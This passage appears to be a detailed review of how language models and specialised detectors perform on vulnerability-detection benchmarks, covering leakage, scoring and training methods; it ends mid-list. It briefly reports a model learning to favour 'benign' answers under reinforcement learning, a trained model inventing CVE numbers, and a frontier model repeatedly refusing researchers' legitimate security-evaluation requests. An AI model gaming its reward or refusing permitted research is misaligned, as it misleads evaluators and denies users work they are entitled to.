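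Without examples, tuned GPT-4o (58.7%) and CodeT5P (60.4%) have similar accuracy, since the 1.6-point gap is smaller than its margin of error of about three points. Their F1 scores differ more, at 53% for GPT-4o and 71% for CodeT5P, because GPT-4o flagged 37% of the functions and CodeT5P flagged 85%. Shu and colleagues put the cost of one training run at $86 for GPT-4o and under $6 for a model like CodeT5.

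The paper emphasises the 72.0% that tuned GPT-4o reached with examples. GPT-4o was right and CodeT5P wrong on 608 functions, while the reverse was true on 370, so chance can't explain GPT-4o's lead. The paper's figures put CodeT5P ahead in JavaScript, with 70.6% against 66.4%, although its text says that GPT-4o in this set-up beat all the other models in all seven languages. GPT-4o's biggest leads were in C and C++, where it reached 75.6% and 79.0% on code that CodeT5P could barely judge.

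### The random split and the retrieved examples

The 72.0% may instead reflect leakage between the training and test sets. Shu and colleagues divided the functions at random within each language and filtered out exact duplicates, but they describe no rule that keeps the two versions of a function together. Without such a rule, about 80% of the test functions would have their other version in the training set. The two versions share nearly all their text, so a search for similar functions will usually find the other version first, and that version's label is the opposite of the correct answer.

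In the example from the start of the report, a model would have to judge the broken `set_name` while the request also shows the repaired `set_name`, labeled 0. A model that copies the label of the most similar example would be wrong, while one that gives the opposite label would be right without understanding the code. If the search always found a function's other version, giving the opposite label would score 90%, because it would be right on the 80% of functions that have a counterpart and on half of the rest.

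The untuned models behave as if they were copying labels from the examples. When given examples, GPT-3.5 fell from 48.3% to 36.2%, more than 12 standard errors below chance, and DeepSeek-Coder and Llama 3 also ended up well below 50%. Guessing would lead to scores near 50%, and so would confusion caused by the examples, which Shu and colleagues suggest as a possible explanation. Scores this far below chance require something in the request that regularly points to the wrong answer, as the label of a nearly identical function would.

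As a check, they made a second test set in which ordinary functions that no commit had changed replaced the repaired ones, so the search could no longer find the repaired version of a vulnerable function. Of its 6,051 functions, 1,019 were vulnerable. With examples, GPT-3.5's recall was 10 points above its false positive rate, compared with 28 points below in the first test. Tuned GPT-4o with examples lost its lead, with an F1 of 40% against 46% for UniXcoder (flagging everything scores 29%). With examples, GPT-4o's recall exceeded its false positive rate by 28 points whether or not it was tuned.

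The results by type of flaw fit the same explanation. For functions with an out-of-bounds write, tuned GPT-4o judged 22 of 41 correctly without examples, which is about chance, and 34 with them. For SQL injection, where an attacker slips commands into a database query, it improved only from 33 to 36 out of 46. Seeing the same function with one check more or less would help a model a great deal with out-of-bounds writes, while three examples of bugs in other code are unlikely to teach it to check array bounds.

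Shu and colleagues also tested for another kind of leak, whether GPT-4o had already seen the test functions during its general training. They collected 3,138 functions from vulnerabilities of 2024 and 2025, prepared them in the same way, and ran the tuned GPT-4o on them. It scored 54.8% without examples and 78.7% with them. They conclude that the model does not merely repeat memorised patterns. But the low score without examples suggests that GPT-4o's ability on new code was modest, and that nearly all the rest of its score came from the examples. If the examples came from the new collection, they could again have included the repaired twins. If they came from the older training set, that explanation fails, and the 24-point gain is hard to account for. Rerunning the test with both versions of each function on the same side of the split would show whether the twins caused the gain.

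The random split could raise or lower the scores of trained models that are given no examples. A detector that has memorised the repaired `set_name` as benign will tend to label the vulnerable version benign too, which lowers its score. But one commit often makes the same repair in many functions, for instance by adding a call to a routine that cleans user input. A detector trained on some of these repaired functions can learn to treat the routine's name as a sign of safe code, which raises its score on the others. PrimeVul's split avoids both effects. *MulVuln* (2025), which presents a later trained detector for several languages, uses the same random split, so the same question applies to its results.

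The comparison without examples is therefore more reliable. In that comparison, training raised GPT-4o's performance only to the level of a small code model.

### DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-plus

Shu and colleagues gave the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-plus the basic request without examples. The models' accuracies, 52.2% and 53.5% respectively, are the highest of any untuned model. QwQ-plus is detectably above chance, and DeepSeek-R1 is borderline. QwQ-plus also leads GPT-4o by 3.6 percentage points, slightly more than the margin of error of about 3.1, while DeepSeek-R1's lead of 2.3 points could be luck.

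The order of the two reasoning models reverses on F1, where DeepSeek-R1 scores 58% and QwQ-plus 51%, because DeepSeek-R1 flagged 64% of the functions as vulnerable and QwQ-plus 45%. Both scores are below the 67% that flagging every function would achieve. Shu and colleagues describe the two as only slightly better than random guessing and question whether the gain justifies the longer running time.

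Even this small gain may not be due entirely to better models. With a prompt that allows only a 1 or 0 as the answer, GPT-4o answers without writing any analysis, while a reasoning model still writes out its analysis first. GPT-4o might have scored closer to the reasoning models if it had been prompted to answer step by step. The effect is probably not large, though, since chain of thought had raised GPT-4's net score on PrimeVul by about one point.

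CodeT5P outscored the two reasoning models by 8.2 and 6.9 points, and fine-tuned GPT-4o, given no examples, outscored them by 6.6 and 5.3 points. On this test, the fine-tuned detectors of 2025 still beat reasoning models that had not been fine-tuned, although CodeT5P owed its lead to languages other than C and C++. Shu and colleagues did not train a reasoning model on the task, so their results don't show how much better such a model would do.

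### Large gains on textbook flaws

The OWASP Benchmark is a suite of more than 2,000 Java test cases for evaluating security scanners. Each case contains either one of 11 types of vulnerability or a harmless counterpart. Johnson, Fomina and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models*, ran 22 language models on it to choose one for a programming tool that explains scanner warnings. They repeated the test after renaming all the variables, methods and classes.

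One of the weaker models, Gemma2, flagged almost every case and had a precision of 53%, so a little over half of the cases must be vulnerable. Flagging every case would give an F1 of about 69%. The false positive rates in the table are estimates based on that share of vulnerable cases.

| OWASP Benchmark (%) | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 after renaming | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
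| GPT-4o-mini | 54 | 98 | 70 | 70 | about 90 |
| GPT-4o | 59 | 100 | 74 | 69 | about 75 |
| o3-mini | 82 | 90 | 86 | 86 | about 20 |
| GPT-5-mini | 72 | 96 | 83 | 84 | about 40 |
| GPT-5 | 78 | 98 | 87 | 84 | about 30 |
| Flagging everything | 53 | 100 | 69 | 69 | 100 |

F1 rises by 17 points from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5, which understates the change. GPT-4o-mini's F1 of 70% is close to what a model would score by flagging every case as vulnerable, and it did flag nearly all the safe ones. GPT-5 correctly cleared about 70% of the safe cases and still found 98% of the flaws.

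The gain seems to come more from reasoning than from the models being newer. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model released in January 2025, matched GPT-5, released that August. Renaming identifiers in the code lowered GPT-5's score by three points and left o3-mini's unchanged, so the models aren't simply relying on telltale names. But renaming leaves the code's structure intact, so a model could still recognise a public test case from its training data.

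*Advancing Software Vulnerability Detection with Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports a similar ranking of models on C and C++ files from the Software Assurance Reference Dataset, another collection of labelled test cases. DeepSeek-R1 reached an accuracy of 95.1% and an F1 of 96.6%, while o3-mini reached 93.4% and 95.2%. GPT-4o-mini's F1 was about 93% and Claude 3.5 Haiku's was about 87%.

These F1 scores are higher than those on the OWASP Benchmark partly because more of the files are vulnerable. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy and F1 imply that at least 70% are, so flagging every file would give an F1 of about 83%. Claude 3.5 Haiku scores only a few points above that. The study removed comments and replaced file names that contained the answer, but it doesn't report renaming anything inside the code, so names there may have helped the models.

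### The same flaws a year later

In *Secure Coding with AI*, Belozerov, Barclay and Sami (2025) repeated one experiment with newer models. They took C, C++ and C# code from DevGPT, a collection of developers' conversations with ChatGPT. Static scanners, which search code for risky patterns without running it, flagged possible flaws, and the researchers confirmed or rejected each one by hand. They then asked language models to find and repair the security issues in the code.

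In October 2024, GPT-4o found 18 of 32 confirmed flaws, or 56%. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 found 46 of 56, GPT-5 found 44 and Claude Opus 4.1 found 45, or about 80% each. Belozerov and colleagues call this a substantial increase in capability within one year.

The two sets of flaws differ but have 28 in common. Of these, GPT-4o found 16 (57%), GPT-4.1 23 (82%), GPT-5 21 (75%) and Claude Opus 4.1 22 (79%). The newer models therefore still did better on identical code, but the sample is very small. GPT-5 found nine flaws that GPT-4o missed and missed four that GPT-4o found. If each model were equally likely to find a flaw the other missed, a split at least that uneven would occur about 27% of the time.

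A more basic problem is that the experiment measures only recall, so a program that flagged every file would find all 56 flaws. Belozerov and colleagues did not measure a false alarm rate, but they describe one file containing only a harmless line that prints a fixed message. All three newer models reported several weaknesses in it. The instruction that they "must find security issues" may have encouraged this. Part of the rise from 56% to 80% could therefore reflect a greater tendency to report weaknesses.

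The retest also provides no evidence of a special benefit from reasoning. GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model, found slightly more flaws than GPT-5.

### Newer models on real functions

Two more benchmarks from 2025 tested some of the same models on functions from open-source projects. In *SECVULEVAL*, Ahmed, Shiri Harzevili and colleagues (2025) used a chain of steps rather than a single prompt. A language model plans the analysis, requests definitions from elsewhere in the program, gives a verdict and then checks it. They ran five models on 300 C and C++ functions, 120 of them vulnerable.

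Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best F1, 53.9%, followed by GPT-4.1 with 52.3%. Flagging all 300 functions as vulnerable would give an F1 of 57%. Precision was about 42% for Claude and 41% for GPT-4.1, and 40% of the functions were vulnerable, so a function flagged by either model was barely more likely to be vulnerable than one picked at random. Codestral, an open model with 22 billion parameters, had a lower F1 of 46.6% but a higher precision of 47.4%. It flagged fewer functions and distinguished vulnerable from non-vulnerable functions at least as well as Claude did.

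Ahmed and colleagues also checked by hand whether the models had pointed to the right statements for the right reason. By that standard, F1 fell to 23.8% for Claude and 22.4% for GPT-4.1. In one function that tests a pointer and uses it four lines later, GPT-4.1 reported the use as a possible null dereference, a kind of mistake GPT-4 also made.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported more encouraging results in *TREAT*, which measured the accuracy of 26 models on PrimeVul functions using several wordings of the prompt. GPT-3.5 scored 45.8%, GPT-4o 60.3%, GPT-4.1 59.8%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 61.8%, GPT-5 67.3% and Claude Sonnet 4 69.5%.

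Newer models mostly did better here than older ones from the same company, but reasoning models had no general advantage. DeepSeek-R1 beat DeepSeek-V3 by 56.5% to 51.5%, while o3-mini, which had done very well on the OWASP Benchmark, scored only 50.5%, almost ten points below GPT-4o. Prompt wording also had a large effect, moving Claude 3.5 Haiku's rank between 3rd and 18th. If most of the functions in a sample are benign, models that flag few functions get higher accuracy, so small differences between models may be a poor measure of how well they recognise flaws.

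### What separates the two groups of tests

F1 scores from different tests can be compared only relative to the F1 score that flagging every function as vulnerable would get on each test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended reasoning. It is listed in the table as a non-reasoning model because Ahmed and colleagues do not report switching the reasoning on.

| F1 (%) | Non-reasoning models | Reasoning models | Flagging everything |
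|---|---|---|---|
| REEF, real functions and their fixes | GPT-4o 42 | QwQ-plus 51, DeepSeek-R1 58 | 67 |
| 300 real C and C++ functions | GPT-4.1 52, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 54 | | 57 |
| OWASP Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini 70, GPT-4o 74 | o3-mini 86, GPT-5 87 | 69 |
| Software Assurance Reference Dataset | GPT-4o-mini 93 | o3-mini 95, DeepSeek-R1 97 | 83 |

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini each did very well on artificial code and came close to chance on real code, so the models alone cannot explain the difference. The choice of benign code probably explains part of it. When Shu and colleagues replaced the repaired functions with ordinary unchanged ones, the recall of untuned GPT-3.5 without examples went from 4 points below its false positive rate to 12 points above it. GPT-4o's recall went from equal to its false positive rate to 8 points above it. This may also be why Gao and colleagues reported higher scores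 on PrimeVul than those from the paired tests, if their benign functions were mostly ordinary ones.

Function length also matters. In the test by Ahmed and colleagues, the vulnerable functions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet recognised had a median of 33 lines, and those it missed had a median of 71. The code that Belozerov and colleagues drew on averages about 19 lines per file. A short test case can also contain the whole flaw, from where outside data enters to where it does damage. In real code, one end of that path is often in another function. Extra reasoning helps a model follow a path through the code it is given, but cannot supply the part that lies outside it.

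Neither Johnson and colleagues nor Belozerov and colleagues ran a fine-tuned detector in their textbook tests, so the gains they measured show progress among general models but not how far these models have closed the gap with fine-tuned detectors.

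## A 7-billion-parameter specialist against successive frontier models

Two later studies compared trained detectors with general models on a mix of textbook cases and real functions. In December 2025, Nie and colleagues reported that VulnLLM-R, their specialised reasoning model with seven billion parameters, beat OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In May 2026, *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* tested six newer general models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on a sample of the same data. A specialised model again did best, but it was a different model and much larger than VulnLLM-R.

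### How VulnLLM-R learned to write analyses

Nie and colleagues collected about 13,000 training samples in Python, C and C++. Many came from Juliet, an artificial test suite in which each program can be compiled in a flawed or a harmless version. PrimeVul supplied longer, real functions. ARVO, a collection of reproducible crashes in open-source software, supplied flaws that involve several functions, and three smaller datasets supplied the rest. Juliet's function names often contain "good" or "bad", so the researchers replaced those names and deleted all comments. They also removed samples that shared a run of 20 or more tokens across the training and test sets.

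In an early attempt, the researchers trained on PrimeVul as published. The resulting models performed poorly, which they attributed to wrong labels and missing context. They then asked o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, twice each, whether a function's text was enough to judge whether it was vulnerable, and a person reviewed every function that any model flagged as doubtful. In another attempt, they used only repaired functions as benign examples. Many repairs add a single line, so the model learned shortcuts, and the researchers added ordinary benign functions to the training data.

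Nie and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B each analyse every sample eight times, and kept the shortest analysis that ended in a right answer for the small model to imitate. Earlier work on mathematics and general coding had found it unnecessary to remove wrong answers, because a model can learn how to structure an argument even from one that goes wrong. Nie and colleagues argue that a small model knows too little about security to do this without also learning the errors.

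The filter left much of the data without a usable analysis. For samples on which every attempt had failed, the researchers wrote guidance on how to judge the type of flaw, 73 pieces for 19 types, and queried the two teachers again. For one kind of buffer overflow, for instance, they instructed the teachers to recognise an added condition on the data's size as a fix. This would direct a teacher that kept flagging the repaired `set_name` to the new check on `len`. The guidance recovered about 30% more training data. The researchers then deleted it from the requests, so the small model had to learn to produce the same analysis from the code alone.

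VulnLLM-R is a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model from Alibaba, fine-tuned first on the full analyses and then on summaries of them written by DeepSeek-R1. The second round raised the scores and removed much of the repeated double-checking. VulnLLM-R writes an average of 362 tokens per answer, not many more than the 283 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the paper counts as a non-reasoning model. At test time, VulnLLM-R answers four times to produce a shortlist of two to five possible flaw types, then uses the shortlist to give a final verdict.

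Reinforcement learning made the model worse. The reward was highest when both the verdict and the flaw type were right, and the model became much more likely to answer "benign". Nie and colleagues suspect that it learned to favor the easier answer, since a benign verdict doesn't require naming a flaw type.

### VulnLLM-R against the models of 2025

VulnLLM-R had a higher F1 than o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B in each of the three language groups. The paper shows the rivals' scores in a chart but doesn't state the margins in its text. There is some doubt about which OpenAI model it beat, because the paper names o3 but the research group's page for the released model, UCSB-SURFI's *VulnLLM-R-7B*, names o3-mini.

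It is unusual for a student model to outscore both its teachers, but VulnLLM-R had two advantages they lacked. It learned only from the cases in which a teacher was right, sometimes with human help, and it trained on functions from the same collections as the test.

Nie and colleagues also trained two variants of their own model, which makes the effect of the written analyses easier to judge. One variant answers without writing an analysis. The other learned from the teachers' raw analyses, including the wrong ones. "New types" are kinds of flaw that do not occur in the training data. They make up 6 of the 24 types in the Python test and 14 of the 45 in the C and C++ test.

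| F1 | Python, all | Python, new types | C, all | C, new types | Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulnLLM-R | 0.723 | 0.719 | 0.737 | 0.776 | 0.870 |
| Trained without analyses | 0.797 | 0.497 | 0.784 | 0.683 | 0.727 |
| Trained on unfiltered analyses | 0.675 | 0.580 | 0.570 | 0.359 | 0.690 |

On the full Python and C sets, the variant that answers directly beats the reasoning variant by seven and five points respectively, although the paper presents reasoning as the better choice throughout. Its lead on familiar flaw types must be larger, since the full sets include the new types, on which it does badly. Writing out an analysis therefore seems to have helped the model on new flaw types but made it worse on familiar ones. The Python evidence for this is limited because the whole test has 142 functions, and if they are spread evenly over the types, only about 36 contain or relate to a new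 one.

Filtering had a more consistent effect. The model trained on raw analyses did worst in every column except new Python types, although some of the gap between it and VulnLLM-R comes from the later training on summaries.

VulnLLM-R's best score, 0.870, is on Java, which was absent from its training data. But all 5,809 Java samples come from Juliet, and the model had trained on Juliet programs in C and C++, so the test cases were in a new language but a familiar style. The Java samples make up 75% of the 7,751 in the test, and the C and C++ portion contains more Juliet programs. At least three quarters of the test is therefore synthetic, and a score pooled over all of it is weak evidence of performance on real functions.

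The C and C++ result is also uncertain. The paper gives VulnLLM-R's score for C and C++ as 0.737 in one place and 0.601 in another, with no explanation, while its Python and Java scores differ by about two points at most between the two places. The discrepancy matters because the lower figure is close to the 0.57 that a program would get on the C and C++ functions by flagging every one, if the flaw type didn't count.

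The lower figure comes from a comparison of base models, in which Nie and colleagues applied the same recipe to Qwen3-8B, a newer model of similar size. F1 rose from 0.601 to 0.649 in C and C++ and from 0.730 to 0.798 in Python, but fell by about one point in Java. The training data did not change, so the gains came from the better base model.

The comparison did not include small code models such as CodeBERT. The only rival detector trained for the task was LLMxCPG, which gives a one-word verdict on code extracted by a program-analysis tool. Nie and colleagues retrained it on their own data, and it scored well below VulnLLM-R. The results therefore concern a new kind of trained detector and do not show how o3 would have compared with the older, small code models.

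### Six models of 2026 on 150 functions

*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* uses a balanced sample of the same test data, with functions in C, Java and Python. Its five authors work at SuperIntel, which built the winning model, and they argue for this kind of product. The winner, called Defense, is an open-source model with 80 billion parameters that SuperIntel trained further on tens of thousands of generated examples of attacks, diagnoses and repairs. It is designed to answer "benign" in uncertain cases.

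The paper doesn't state how many of the 150 functions are vulnerable, but its rates and counts imply the number. The Defense model found 66 vulnerable functions, a recall of 0.846, so there must be 78 in total. Its seven false alarms are 9.7% of the benign functions, so 72 functions are benign. The results for the other six models give the same totals.

The paper's reported F1 is an average of the scores for the vulnerable and benign classes. The last column gives the usual F1, for the vulnerable class alone, calculated from the counts.

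| | Vulnerable functions found (of 78) | False alarms (of 72) | False positive rate | Accuracy | F1 as reported | F1, vulnerable class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense model | 66 | 7 | 9.7% | 87.3% | 0.873 | 0.874 |
| Codex 5.3 | 64 | 11 | 15.3% | 83.3% | 0.833 | 0.837 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70 | 20 | 27.8% | 81.3% | 0.811 | 0.833 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71 | 26 | 36.1% | 78.0% | 0.774 | 0.811 |
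| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 31 | 43.1% | 75.3% | 0.742 | 0.796 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 33 | 45.8% | 72.7% | 0.714 | 0.773 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58 | 24 | 33.3% | 70.7% | 0.705 | 0.725 |
| Flagging everything | 78 | 72 | 100% | 52.0% | 0.342 | 0.684 |

The models differ far more in false alarms than in the flaws they find. Four of the six general models found more vulnerable functions than the Defense model. At the rates in the table, if 56 of 1,000 functions were vulnerable, as in VulSpot, the Defense model would raise about 47 correct alarms and 92 false ones. Claude Opus 4.7 would raise about 51 correct alarms and 341 false ones. Both models could raise fewer false alarms on ordinary functions, but the difference between them matters a great deal to anyone who has to read the alarms.

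Most of the errors were on C functions. Four of the six general models had a recall of at least 95% on C and a precision of 58% or less. If half of the C functions were vulnerable, these models flagged more than two thirds of the benign ones. The Defense model made no errors on Java, where all the test data comes from Juliet, a public, artificial test suite. A perfect score on such a suite is a good reason to check for overlap between the model's training examples and the test functions, but the paper describes no such check. The general models may also have been trained on some of the test functions.

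GPT-5.4 came last, but it is the only general model that ran without reasoning, so its score is a poor measure of that generation. Among the others, more reasoning did not lead to better results. Codex 5.3, the best of them, used an average of 572 tokens per function, while Claude Opus 4.7 used 3,261 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 3,961.

The abstract of an earlier version of *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* names Claude Opus 4.6 instead of 4.7. The researchers also tried to include Claude Opus 4.8, but their requests were repeatedly refused as a cybersecurity risk.

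### Whether the specialist's lead could be luck

The Defense model classified 131 of the 150 functions correctly, and Codex 5.3 classified 125 correctly. The Defense model's F1 for the vulnerable class was 0.038 higher. If the two models' errors are independent, the margin of error on that difference is about 0.08, twice the lead. The difference in false alarms, 7 against 11, is also well within what chance could produce.

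The two models can't be ranked on this evidence. Their errors may well overlap, which would make the comparison more precise, but the paper gives only totals. From those totals, the Defense model's lead would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if Codex 5.3 had also failed on all 19 functions that the Defense model got wrong. If Codex 5.3 judged even one of them correctly, a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time or more.

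The result is more certain for the other models. The Defense model's false positive rate is 18 points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's (margin of error about 12 points) and 26 points lower than Claude Opus 4.7's (about 13 points). But Gemini 3.1 Pro found four more vulnerable functions than the Defense model, and the six-point difference in accuracy between them could be chance. The claim that every general model trails the specialist therefore holds for false alarms, except for Codex 5.3, but is much weaker for overall performance.

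### What the two dates allow

The two studies don't show whether the specialist's lead shrank between the models of 2025 and those of 2026, because no model was tested in both. The SuperIntel study did not include VulnLLM-R, and it did not rerun o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet to show how hard its sample was. The second study's specialist also has more than 11 times as many parameters as the first's.

The mix of languages alone could change the scores by more than the lead in dispute. VulnLLM-R's F1 scores for the three languages average about 0.84 when weighted by the number of functions in the full test, because Juliet's Java programs dominate. With equal weights, the average is 0.78, or 0.73 if the lower set of scores is the right one. On a sample with equal shares of the three languages, VulnLLM-R might therefore score between 0.73 and 0.78, inside the range of the six general models of 2026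 and below the best of them. This is a rough guess, since the samples also differ in their share of vulnerable functions. VulnLLM-R's low score in the OpenVul comparison, which the next section covers, is another reason not to assume that it would still win.

Both studies also require a model to name the right type of flaw, so their F1 differs from the one in most other comparisons. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* counts a detection only if the CWE code matches exactly, but the codes overlap. The flaw in `set_name` is an out-of-bounds write (CWE-787). It is also a stack-based buffer overflow (CWE-121), because the buffer is on the stack, the memory a program uses for a function's local variables. A model that explained the missing check and answered "CWE-121" would get no credit if the label were CWE-787. For their tests on whole projects, Nie and colleagues merged several such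 codes to avoid this problem.

A model trained on data with the same labelling habits can learn which of two codes the test counts as correct, and VulnLLM-R's shortlist step also helps it choose, whereas general models have to guess. Codex 5.3 may therefore have flagged some of the 14 vulnerable functions counted as missed, but under a neighbouring code. If it did so for seven of them, and the Defense model did so for none of its 12 misses, Codex 5.3 would be more accurate at judging whether a function is vulnerable. The rule can't explain the false alarms, because any type is wrong on a benign function. It also means that the general models may have flagged even more functions than the table shows.

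The two studies agree that further training can still produce a model that matches or beats much larger general models on this kind of data, mainly because it raises fewer false alarms. General models also score well above chance in both studies, though they don't on every test. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's paired tests on PrimeVul functions, Claude Opus 4.8 had an F1 of 0.60, below the 0.67 that flagging every function as vulnerable would give.

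A direct comparison would be fairly easy because VulnLLM-R's weights and the test data are public. Running it and Codex 5.3 on all 1,282 C and C++ functions, and scoring the verdict separately from the flaw type, would reduce the margin of error on the difference in accuracy to about three percentage points.

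## Scoring the explanation as well as the verdict in OpenVul

A model can correctly call a function vulnerable for the wrong reason. For example, it might flag the broken `set_name` because nothing checks whether `u` is a null pointer, and never mention `len`. That answer would get full credit on most tests. The two studies of specialists required the right CWE code, which catches some of these guesses but also rejects good explanations given with a related code. Li and colleagues instead had a second language model read each explanation and decide whether it identifies the true cause. They call their dataset, training framework and trained model OpenVul.

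### Pairs with context, and a judge

Li and colleagues merged PrimeVul with SecVulEval, the benchmark by Ahmed and colleagues, and kept only vulnerable functions paired with their fixed versions. They removed duplicates and comments, then split the data by commit date into 15,594 functions for training, 1,968 for tuning and 1,970 (985 pairs) for testing.

Each function comes with code from elsewhere in the program: type definitions, macros, global variables and the functions it calls. The average function has 729 tokens, and the context adds another 1,270. *VULPO* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper from the same group, gives an example of why this context can matter. A Linux kernel function uses the result of a helper called `devm_kasprintf` without checking it. Nothing in the function shows that the helper can return a null pointer, and Qwen3-4B, a small general model from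 Alibaba, consistently judged the function safe. It found the missing check when the helper's code was added. OpenVul's context doesn't include a function's callers, though, so a model still couldn't tell whether they limit `len` before calling `set_name`.

The judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, reads the explanation alongside the CVE description, the commit message and the code change. For the vulnerable version, an answer must flag the function and give the true root cause, but it may also list other flaws. For the fixed version, the judge rejects only answers that report the same cause as still present. It accepts reports of any other flaw, even a similar overflow a few lines away, because the data show only that the known vulnerability is gone.

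A model can therefore get a pair right while calling both versions vulnerable. For example, it could report the missing check on `len` in the broken `set_name` and a possible null pointer in the repaired one, which would fail the plain paired test. This scoring difference and the added context make OpenVul a different task, so its percentages aren't comparable with the earlier pair-correct rates. Li and colleagues say that the lenient rule gives an upper bound on precision.

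Each model attempts every pair eight times. Pairwise Pass@1 is its average success rate across those attempts, and Pairwise Pass@8 is the share of pairs it gets right at least once.

Tossing a coin gets 25% of pairs right when only the verdict counts. When the explanation counts too, a model whose answers don't depend on the fix and give the true cause with probability q gets q(1 − q) of pairs right, and q is small if the causes are picked at random. If q is 0.05, the one-try score is 4.75%. Guessing inflates the eight-try score much more, because eight independent guesses of this kind would get 32% of pairs right at least once.

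### General models and older specialists

The first two columns give the percentage scores that Li and colleagues report. The other three are calculated from their pair outcomes. The net score is how often a model names the true cause before the fix, minus how often it names the same cause after the fix.

| | One try | Eight tries | Cause named, vulnerable version | Cause named, fixed version | Net score |
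|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2Vul-7B (specialist) | 3.78 | 16.24 | 9.1 | 14.9 | −5.8 |
| VulnLLM-R-7B (specialist) | 5.08 | 21.73 | 6.8 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.45 | 22.23 | 8.6 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.98 | 26.09 | 15.9 | 5.4 | 10.5 |
| o4-mini | 15.98 | 31.78 | 18.2 | 3.3 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.26 | 35.43 | 18.5 | 5.2 | 13.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.66 | 39.29 | 23.0 | 5.2 | 17.8 |
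| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 21.55 | 42.03 | 25.0 | 9.1 | 15.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 22.50 | 42.13 | 26.1 | 5.5 | 20.6 |

Even DeepSeek-V3.1 missed the true cause in about three quarters of the vulnerable functions, though it got three times as many pairs right as Qwen3-4B.

Both older specialists scored below Qwen3-4B, which has fewer parameters and no training on the task. VulnLLM-R had beaten much larger models in its makers' tests. Li and colleagues suspect its training data, because its makers filtered the teachers' analyses by verdict and flaw type, and an analysis can name the right type but get the cause wrong. An unfamiliar prompt may also have hurt it. When Cichoń and Dmitruk tested VulnLLM-R, 27% of its answers gave no verdict in the requested form. It also trailed Qwen3-4B in their plain paired test, with a net score of 4.6 points to 9.6, so OpenVul's judge probably doesn't fully explain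 its low score.

### Explanations written with the answer in hand

R2Vul's low score has a more specific explanation. In *R2Vul*, Weyssow, Li and colleagues (2025) had a large model write a good analysis and a flawed one for every training function. For a vulnerable function, the prompt for the good analysis included the label, the CWE code and the CVE description. For the flawed analysis, they swapped the label and had the model justify the wrong verdict. They then trained a small model to prefer the good analysis. ReVD, another 2025 method, also learns from pairs of preferred and rejected explanations.

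Li and colleagues call this way of producing explanations rationalization. They compared it with rejection sampling, in which the teacher model gets only the input the student will get. DeepSeek-R1-0528 analysed each function eight times without the answer, and the judge discarded every analysis that got the root cause wrong. A Qwen3-4B trained on the remaining analyses had three times the one-try score of one trained on rationalized analyses.

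The student trained on rationalized data learned to report CVE numbers and flaw types that had nothing to do with the code, apparently because its teacher had relied on facts that the code doesn't contain. Deleting the teacher's reasoning and keeping only its final answers raised the score by 37%, but it was still far below the score with rejection sampling. However, rejection sampling removes functions from the training data if the teacher fails on them eight times.

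All the models in the next table are versions of Qwen3-4B, so the differences come from training. DPO and ORPO are two standard ways to train a model on preferred and rejected answers.

| | One try | Eight tries | Cause named, vulnerable version | Cause named, fixed version | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.45 | 22.23 | 8.6 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| ReVD | 4.63 | 23.25 | 7.0 | 17.2 | −10.2 |
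| R2Vul | 5.36 | 25.99 | 7.2 | 9.8 | −2.6 |
| MARCO | 11.52 | 27.51 | 12.9 | 3.0 | 9.9 |
| Imitation only | 14.95 | 34.62 | 17.3 | 5.4 | 12.0 |
| Imitation, then ORPO | 15.13 | 36.24 | 18.1 | 7.5 | 10.6 |
| Imitation, then DPO | 16.94 | 40.30 | 19.8 | 7.0 | 12.8 |
| OpenVul (imitation, then reinforcement learning) | 21.08 | 47.01 | 26.0 | 10.0 | 16.0 |

The negative net scores of ReVD and R2Vul are odd because they mean that these models named the cause more often after the fix than before it. A newly added check might make a model more likely to identify the danger but not to recognize that the check prevents it. The judge also gets different instructions for the two versions, so a model that gives the same answer for both may not score exactly zero.

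### What the reward teaches

For reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues used an algorithm called GRPO. The model writes several answers about one function, and each answer receives a reward r. Its advantage is

(r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all the answers receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that function.

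The most obvious reward is +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Suppose a model writes eight answers about the broken `set_name`. Four flag it because of the null pointer, which is the wrong explanation, and four call it safe. The four that flag it have an advantage of +1, so training makes the wrong explanation more likely. On the repaired version, the same explanation is penalized, so training alternately encourages and discourages it, and the model never learns about `len`.

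If the reward required the right root cause, all eight answers would receive −1, and the model would not change. If one of the eight mentioned the missing check, it would have an advantage of about 2.6, and the others would have about −0.4 each.

Guesses like this are common. Li and colleagues examined 400 answers from the untrained Qwen3-4B, and 138 of them correctly called a vulnerable function vulnerable. Their percentages imply that only 15 of the 138 named the true cause. *DREA* (2026) calls the share of correct alarms with a wrong explanation the Lucky Hit Rate, which here would be 89%. Checking the CWE code was an unreliable substitute for checking the cause. Nine of the 16 answers with an acceptable code got the cause wrong, and eight of the 122 with a wrong code got the cause right.

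Li and colleagues compared four rewards:

- **Verdict.** The model ended up worse than it had been after imitation training alone.
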